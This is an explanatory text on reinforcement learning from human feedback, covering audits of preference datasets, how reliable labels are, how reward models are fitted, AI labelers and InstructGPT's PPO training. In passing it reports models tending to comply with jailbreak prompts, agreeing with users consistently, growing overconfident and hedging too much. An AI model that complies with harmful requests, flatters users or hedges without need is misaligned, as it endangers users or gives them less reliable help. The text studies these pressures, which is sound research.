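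Collecting more labels on each pair reduces the guesswork. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, has five judgements per pair. One of its estimates of the limit on accuracy assumes that a perfect predictor would get every 5–0 or 4–1 split right and have to guess on every 3–2 split.

The limit applies only to predictors that are not given the labeler's identity. Labelers may split evenly on a pair because none of them has a firm view, or because half would always choose A and the other half always B. In the second case, a model given the labeler's identity could predict the choice perfectly.

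### How to audit a preference dataset

A reward model's scores do not show what labelers were rewarding. Researchers can test for a bias they suspect, such as a preference for long answers, but they may miss biases they haven't thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds patterns in labelers' preferences without researchers having to specify them in advance.

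The researchers first describe how the two responses in each pair differ. A language model converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses each difference using an average of about four out of 32 features.

The features start out as unlabeled numbers, so the second step is to describe them in words. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if this model's answers correlate significantly with the feature.

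Finally, a regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. The researchers control for length because labelers are well known to prefer longer responses, and without the control, features resembling length appear in the results.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Four contain judgements made for research or training: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website that compares models, the Reddit dataset uses votes on comments, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of sources. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because their method is unlikely to detect correctness. These are some of the effects they found:

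| Dataset | What the response does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
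| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps over changes of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture is trained to both reward and penalise the same behaviour.

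A dataset can also only reveal preferences about things that differ between the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and those differed in content. PRISM's researchers could have learned little about a value that all 21 models expressed equally, however many labels they collected. Developers can run the first two steps of the audit before paying for labels, to check that the responses vary in the ways they care about.

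When the researchers read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

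On LMArena, three of the five strongest preferences were potentially unsafe. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the second. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the modified data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

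This small correction produced a large gain, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing a label also overrules the person who gave it, which matters if the votes carry authority, in Coyne's terms.

The features capture about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, so the audit misses part of what labelers reward. The correlations it finds also may not be the reasons for people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably cared about small classes, but the choice is equally consistent with a preference for names early in the alphabet.

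Their remedy is a system that tells people in plain language, after each choice, what it has inferred about their preferences and lets them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, these corrections made the system better at predicting later choices. InstructGPT's labelers could have supplied similar information, since they already answered questions about each response before ranking it.

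### Length, formatting and confidence

Concern about superficial features is older than these audits. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5 and another check them for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors and contradicting material in the prompt lowered them much less.

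The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or assertively, and compared the errors crowdworkers found with those the researchers found by checking carefully themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Asking labelers to look specifically for errors therefore does not remove the bias, because tone affects what they notice. Labelers also miss errors because they lack knowledge, which is a separate problem.

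Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, and complex language at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this was bias, since good responses may sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They took this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but called it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

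In later results, the preference for confident responses depends on the setting, and instructions and subject matter can apparently reverse it. The preference appears in HH-RLHF and on Reddit. But in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definite opinions were 8 points less likely to win. OpenAI's researchers told labelers to reward humility, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much.

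Formatting has a more consistent effect. Movva and colleagues found a preference for structured text over prose across the datasets. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, but annotators also differed most on this preference. The researchers estimated that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs, which a single reward model would not reflect.

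Some of the bias towards length may come from training rather than from the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information about preferences, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher, and this tendency was stronger than in a model trained on the original labels. Careless labeling could therefore make a model wordier even if no labeler cared about length.

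### Whether a label records a preference at all

All of this assumes that labelers have preferences and that their labels record them. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labelers often have no such preferences, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine the labels.

Their argument draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Other researchers found that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. People also choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent mortality rate, and they may choose A over B but rate B higher.

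Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things a label might reflect. A non-attitude has no preference behind it, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the labeler forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it carries some information but may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or a misreading, and they would fix the task or screen the labelers. They would count only a genuine preference fully as training data.

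They propose four tests to tell these apart:

- Show a labeler the same item again later.
- Reword it without changing the meaning.
- Change the order of the options.
- Check whether the labeler takes consistent positions on related items.

None of these would catch a labeler who consistently takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative. Finding that out requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

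In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

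In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. Less consistent people also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent people could also remove lenient people whose ratings reflect their real views.

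Both datasets use scores, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses, as InstructGPT's labelers did. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to establish that difference, but it suggests that judgements can change even when the two responses are not close. Because the questions were their own, these people did not have to guess what the user wanted.

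Wu tested whether people notice when someone switches their answer. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". This is weaker evidence than a failed retest that people had no preference, because a person can have a good reason for a choice and later forget which text it was. But it does show that a labeler's written explanation is a poor check on the label.

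Defenders of current practice can accept most of these findings. The usual statistical model already treats choices as probabilistic. Someone who would pick A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model that learns this is correct. Labels that reflect no preference should favour neither response, so with enough data they largely cancel out. On this view, these labels waste money but don't change the target.

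Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences is often defensible, but they object that some variation in judgements depends on irrelevant features, such as wording or presentation order. More data will also not remove an error that labelers share. The crowdworkers who overlooked mistakes in assertive text are a clear example. A shared liking for bullet points is harder to classify, since readers may find them useful.

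Near-ties could also matter more than the defence implies. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, whereas reversing the clearest 30 percent left the signal largely intact. Real non-attitudes should do less harm than these reversals, because a labeler with no preference would choose at random rather than reliably pick the worse response.

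Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering labels with their tests produces a better reward model. They suggest starting with a small set of repeated items. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, repeating 1,000 comparisons would cost between $100 and $700.

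## Fitting a reward model to the judgements

Labelers ranked only the responses they saw, but InstructGPT's reinforcement learning produced about 256,000 new ones, and each needed a score. Ouyang and colleagues built a reward model to provide these scores by taking a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and replacing the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score.

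### From scores to probabilities

The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A to B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores of responses A and B into the probability that a labeler prefers A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A scores 1 more than B, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. A difference of 2 gives 88 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

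Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

- x is the prompt.
- y_w is the response the labeler ranked higher (the winner) and y_l the one the labeler ranked lower (the loser).
- r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives response y to prompt x, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
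- E is an average over the dataset of comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm.
- K is the number of responses the labeler ranked. Dividing by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the labeler chose B, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. When 73 percent of labelers choose A, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss. The gap therefore measures how often labelers choose A, not how much better they think it is.

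Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences between scores unchanged, and so the predictions too. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall level by shifting the scores so that labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. But labelers never compared responses to different prompts, so the loss would also stay the same if every score for one prompt rose by 1 and every score for another fell by 1. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1.

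### Batches, passes and model size

When a labeler ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. It learned details of the particular responses and became worse at predicting choices about new ones. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together stopped the overfitting and made predictions on new data much more accurate. It also required less computation, because the model could score each response once and reuse the score in every comparison. Each training step covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

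Even with this arrangement, further passes quickly made predictions on new data worse, so the researchers stopped after one. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, by up to 50 percent made little difference. The supervised fine-tuning model also began to overfit after one pass, judged by its predictions of demonstrations held out of training, but the researchers trained it for 16 passes because the extra passes raised both its reward model scores and people's ratings.

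The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable. That instability was also a problem for the value function, a model that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning, because its training started from the reward model. Using the largest size for both would have greatly increased the computing needed, and in preliminary experiments the 6-billion-parameter version produced equally strong policies. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

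### How one score absorbs disagreement

The reward model's input includes a prompt and a response, but not who judged the response or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This includes a labeler's identity, mood and reading of the instructions, as well as the version of the instructions in force at the time.

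Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to labelers' comparisons provably ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of responses, comparisons that cover every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

The argument is short. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope is zero, and for each response a this means:

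sum over rivals c of σ(score of a − score of c) = sum over rivals c of p(a, c)

Here p(a, c) is the share of judgements that favour a over c. The left side is the total of a's predicted win chances, and the right side is the total in the data. If a's score is no higher than b's, the model gives response a no better chance than b against any other response, and at most an even chance against b itself. Then a's predicted total cannot exceed b's, and by the equation, neither can its total in the data. So the response with the larger total in the data must have the higher score. The researchers also allow for a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a solution exists and does not change the ordering.

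Borda count can differ from majority preference. Say 55 percent of labelers rank A over B over C, and 45 percent rank B over C over A:

| Response | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A beats each rival by 55 to 45, but B has the largest total, so the reward model scores B highest. Solving the equations gives B a score about 0.53 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 37 percent of labelers prefer A to B, but 55 percent do.

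B is not obviously the wrong winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 percent rank A last, and a developer with one model for everybody might reasonably choose the compromise. The result's dependence on C is odder, since no labeler ranks C first, yet without it the same labelers would put A ahead. The developer's choice of which models write the responses for comparison can therefore change which of two good responses wins.

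Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count can reward dishonest voting. If the 55 percent falsely reported A over C over B, B's total would fall to 0.90, C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. InstructGPT's labelers had little reason to do this, but people with a stake in the outcome might.

The theorem's assumptions fit InstructGPT only loosely. One labeler usually ranked all the responses to a prompt, so the data for a single prompt would seldom contain disagreement between labelers. Disagreement arises across similar prompts, for example when some labelers favour cautious answers and others firm ones, and the network has to learn a score for each style.

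### What comparisons leave undetermined

Each comparison counts the same however strongly the labeler feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a small example that no method can recover strength of feeling from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people gain 3 from response B and the other half lose 1, so B is worth 1 on average. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so B is worth −1 on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so a method that uses only the split must give the same answer for both.

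They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on users' choices would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would slightly help the majority and badly hurt the few who need the money. A method that ranked responses by average benefit would keep the information. It would also give more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. The two approaches produce the same ranking if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response. That is plausible when the differences come from careless mistakes, but not when they come from whether a student can get a grant.

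*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices also cannot show which of three situations produced an even split: every labeler wavers, two camps hold firm and opposite views, or everyone sees a tie and picks at random. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. Asking the same people again does, because people in firm camps repeat their answers while waverers' answers vary. A developer can then measure lasting disagreement as the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. To detect ties, a developer has to let labelers decline to choose and keep those answers, which OpenAI did not do.

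The repeat test assumes that a labeler's second answer is independent of the first, so someone who remembers their earlier choice would appear to have a firm preference. The test also needs a lot of data. The researchers' simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question, whereas OpenAI usually collected one, so a developer would have to pool similar prompts.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about labelers who don't read closely. Their choices depend on the value of a response, how much attention they paid, and what they pick by default. For any set of scores, some pattern of defaults would explain the data perfectly, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

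OpenAI's rankings contained some of the missing information, but it was lost when the researchers split them into pairs. Suppose half the labelers rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. A is everybody's second choice, and every pair splits evenly. If half instead ranked A over B over C and half C over B over A, B would be everybody's second choice, but every pair would still split evenly. Only the full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the anonymous pairs are the same in both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites the more general result that identifying different types of labeler requires rankings of at least three responses.

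#### Responses that nobody compared

*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between responses that the training comparisons connect. If labelers compare poems only with other poems, their judgements provide no evidence about how a poem would rank against prose. The reward model will still score both, based on what it has learned about similar text.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured how much this matters. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which contains general requests. For each dataset they calculated the typical gap between scores, as well as "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test.

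| Training data | Score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety had the lowest connectivity and accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity, but its smaller score gaps made pairs harder to order. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. In simulations, however, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, although high connectivity did not guarantee accuracy. Connectivity was lowest when the rejected responses were either all very bad or all nearly as good as the preferred ones.

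#### Preferences that do not fit a single score

The Bradley–Terry model restricts which preferences can occur together. If 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, each difference in score is about 1, so A scores about 2 more than C and the model predicts that 88 percent prefer A to C. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. Suppose three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the fitted model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. An individual can have circular preferences too, if a different quality stands out in each comparison.

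Pukdee and colleagues show that when preference data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest predictions the model allows, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often. More data brings the scores closer to those predictions, not to people's real preferences. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points for data that fitted the model and 6.6 points for data that did not. They suggest that developers should question whether the model fits when someone has made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. The model fits automatically when independent processes produce the preferred and rejected responses.

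### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output either an average and a spread or a probability for each of ten score levels. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. A developer can judge a response by the low end of its range, which penalizes responses that some labelers would strongly dislike.

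They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. They didn't tell the reward models which kind of label they were given. They then gave the models 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
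|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, judged by the low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, judged by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-level model needed no extra labels and roughly halved the harmful choices, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points. The gain came from the cautious rule. Without it, both kinds of model chose the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. In the original data, harmful prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, which made the problem harder. The benefit could be smaller for a developer whose prompts do give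 such clues.

A predicted spread is also hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. They add two yes/no labels per response, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response's scores follow a bell curve. If the response has an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 50 percent chance of clearing the high one, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.

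On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 79.4 percent with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, 78.7 percent with a spread but no extra labels, and between 79.9 and 83.8 percent with extra labels. Extra labels did not always help. After training on another dataset, MultiPref, the ordinary model scored 59.3 percent on a second benchmark, while one of the versions with extra labels scored 58.2 percent.

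The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, so they cost little, and half as many labels worked nearly as well. But the result is harder to interpret because the improved models learned from a capable outside judge as well as from people, and that information might have helped an ordinary reward model too.

Other methods use information about the labeler. The simplest one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), multiplies the score difference by a number for each labeler's reliability. A high number means the labeler nearly always picks the response with the higher score, and a number near 0 means the labeler is guessing. This accounts for careless labelers, but it assumes one correct ordering, so it would treat a thoughtful minority as unreliable. Personalized models instead let the score depend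 on the labeler's background or group.

Group-specific scores would preserve the 55–45 split in the earlier example, but they require more data. If OpenAI had divided its 33,207 reward model prompts evenly among five groups, each group would have had about 6,600. OpenAI would also have needed to know each labeler's group and, later, each user's. The gain might have been modest, since InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training data almost as well as those of labelers in it. Liu and colleagues consider choosing the target the harder problem, because a developer must decide whether to serve the average person, each group or each individual before any of these methods can help.

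A developer who simply wants majority rule can instead train a model to predict the winner of each pair without giving either response a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that such a model can support other voting rules. One is Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority and would choose A in the example. However, the model must compare responses with one another, so nine responses require 36 predictions instead of nine scores.

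### Comparisons labeled by AI

Developers can also replace human labelers with language models. In the 2023 paper *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues prompted OpenAI's models to compare pairs of responses as crowdworkers would. A thousand comparisons cost $300 from humans and $12 from a pool of 13 simulated labelers. The pool agreed with the majority choice of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another crowdworker. The best single prompt reached 68 percent.

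Similar agreement did not produce equally good models. Dubois and colleagues trained one policy on human comparisons and another on GPT-4's, then had people compare each policy's responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Before training on comparisons, the model won 44 percent of the time. Training on human labels raised this to 55 percent, and training on GPT-4's labels raised it to 50 percent, roughly half the improvement for a small fraction of the price. The 5-point difference between the two policies is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

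Like people, the AI labelers favoured long answers and lists. They also favoured whichever response came first and responses written by the same model as the labeler. Randomizing the order deals with the bias towards the first response. The bias towards the labeler's own model is harder to deal with when a developer uses a model to label its own responses.

These prices and models are more than three years old. Judging by the Skywork project's prices, human labels do not seem to have become cheaper. AI judges are now routine in reward model research, although they often supplement human comparisons. Fang and colleagues used two versions of DeepSeek-V4 to produce their extra labels. On HelpSteer3, labels from the Flash version led to 83.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.9 percent for labels from the Pro version.

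AI judges increasingly label the test data as well. Pukdee and colleagues used an existing reward model to relabel their test data, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people. Such results can be misleading if the same judge also labels the training data. When GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the evaluations in AlpacaFarm, the policies seemed to keep improving under heavy training, whereas human judges found that similar policies eventually got worse.

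AI labels also contain less disagreement. A single GPT-4 labeler disagreed with its own majority answer about 10 percent of the time, while a crowdworker disagreed with the human majority 35 percent of the time. To imitate human variety, Dubois and colleagues mixed several models and prompts, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Random reversals make the labels noisier, but they do not reproduce the preferences of a group of people who consistently want something else.

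## Training the language model against the reward

A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score would soon write text unlike anything the labelers had judged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained InstructGPT on an objective with three parts, the first of which is the reward.

### The objective

Training adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_φ(z)]

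- π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and φ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters.
- π_SFT(y | x) is the probability of the same response under the supervised fine-tuning model from which reinforcement learning started.
- The first average runs over customers' prompts and the responses that the policy itself writes. The second runs over passages z from GPT-3's original training text.
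- β is 0.02 and γ is 27.8.

Training subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward model's score, r_θ(x, y). The penalty for a response is a coefficient, β, times the logarithm of how many times as likely the policy is as the starting model to write it. If the policy is ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and at β = 0.02 the penalty is about 0.05. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. At the same β, a KL divergence of 50 lowers the average reward by one unit.

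The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained with this term PPO-ptx and those trained without it PPO. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

### One update, step by step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, raises the objective through many small updates. In InstructGPT's training, one update went like this:

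1. The policy writes one response to each of 512 prompts, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The program also works out the KL penalty for each token separately.
3. Nobody has said which words earned the score, so the value function estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's "advantage" measures how much better things turned out than this estimate.
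4. The program makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It works through the responses in eight groups of 64. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20 percent from its recorded value in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain.
5. For each group, the program adds the adjustment that would improve prediction of the pretraining passages, multiplied by 27.8. It also corrects the value function's estimates.
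6. The program discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

The 20 percent limit is needed because the advantages are calculated for the policy that wrote the responses, and they become unreliable as the policy changes. The limit applies to each update separately, so changes can accumulate over the whole run. InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 responses in about 500 updates, and each prompt came up roughly eight times.

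### Where training would end if it never stopped

Leave out the pretraining term and suppose that the policy could give every response any probability. The best policy then has an exact formula. For one prompt, the objective is:

sum over y of π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_SFT(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × sum over y of π(y) log(π(y) / (π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

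Let Z be the total of π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So the ideal policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

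With β at 0.02, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-unit gap means that 73 percent of labelers prefer the better response. Even a gap of 0.1, where only 52.5 percent prefer it, would multiply the odds by 148. Labelers' slight preference for agreement could therefore lead the model to agree consistently. Only at β = 1 would the multiplier match the labelers' odds, so that two initially equally likely responses one unit apart in reward would appear in a ratio of 73 to 27.

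A policy at this optimum would produce almost nothing but the responses the reward model scores highest. In practice, training stops long before that point, so the length of training matters as well as β.

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper compares models by penalty coefficient rather than by how far they moved from the starting model, so it allows only an indirect check. Labelers rated models poorly when β was 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 would change the ideal multiplier from e^50 to e^100, yet both values worked well. This is consistent with training that stopped before reaching the optimum, but it is weak evidence because both optima are so extreme that they might look alike.

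Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the effect more directly. They edited a reward model to give higher scores to headings, bold text and lists, then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with three values of β. Over the first 30 steps, when the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far a policy moves, formatting increased at about the same rate for all three values. Over 400 steps the increase levelled off, but quadrupling β reduced its final size by only about half, where the formula predicts three-quarters. The training algorithm was a simpler relative of PPO, so the numbers may not carry over to InstructGPT.

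### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer unaligned models. They measured it on public tests. SQuAD v2 asks questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic with a passage's contents. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, and the last test is translation from French to English. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, each on its test's own scale, where higher is better:

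| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
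| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

When prompts contained no worked examples, mixing in pretraining data recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost on SQuAD and two-thirds of that lost on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP it recovered only about a seventh. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations did nearly as badly on DROP, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

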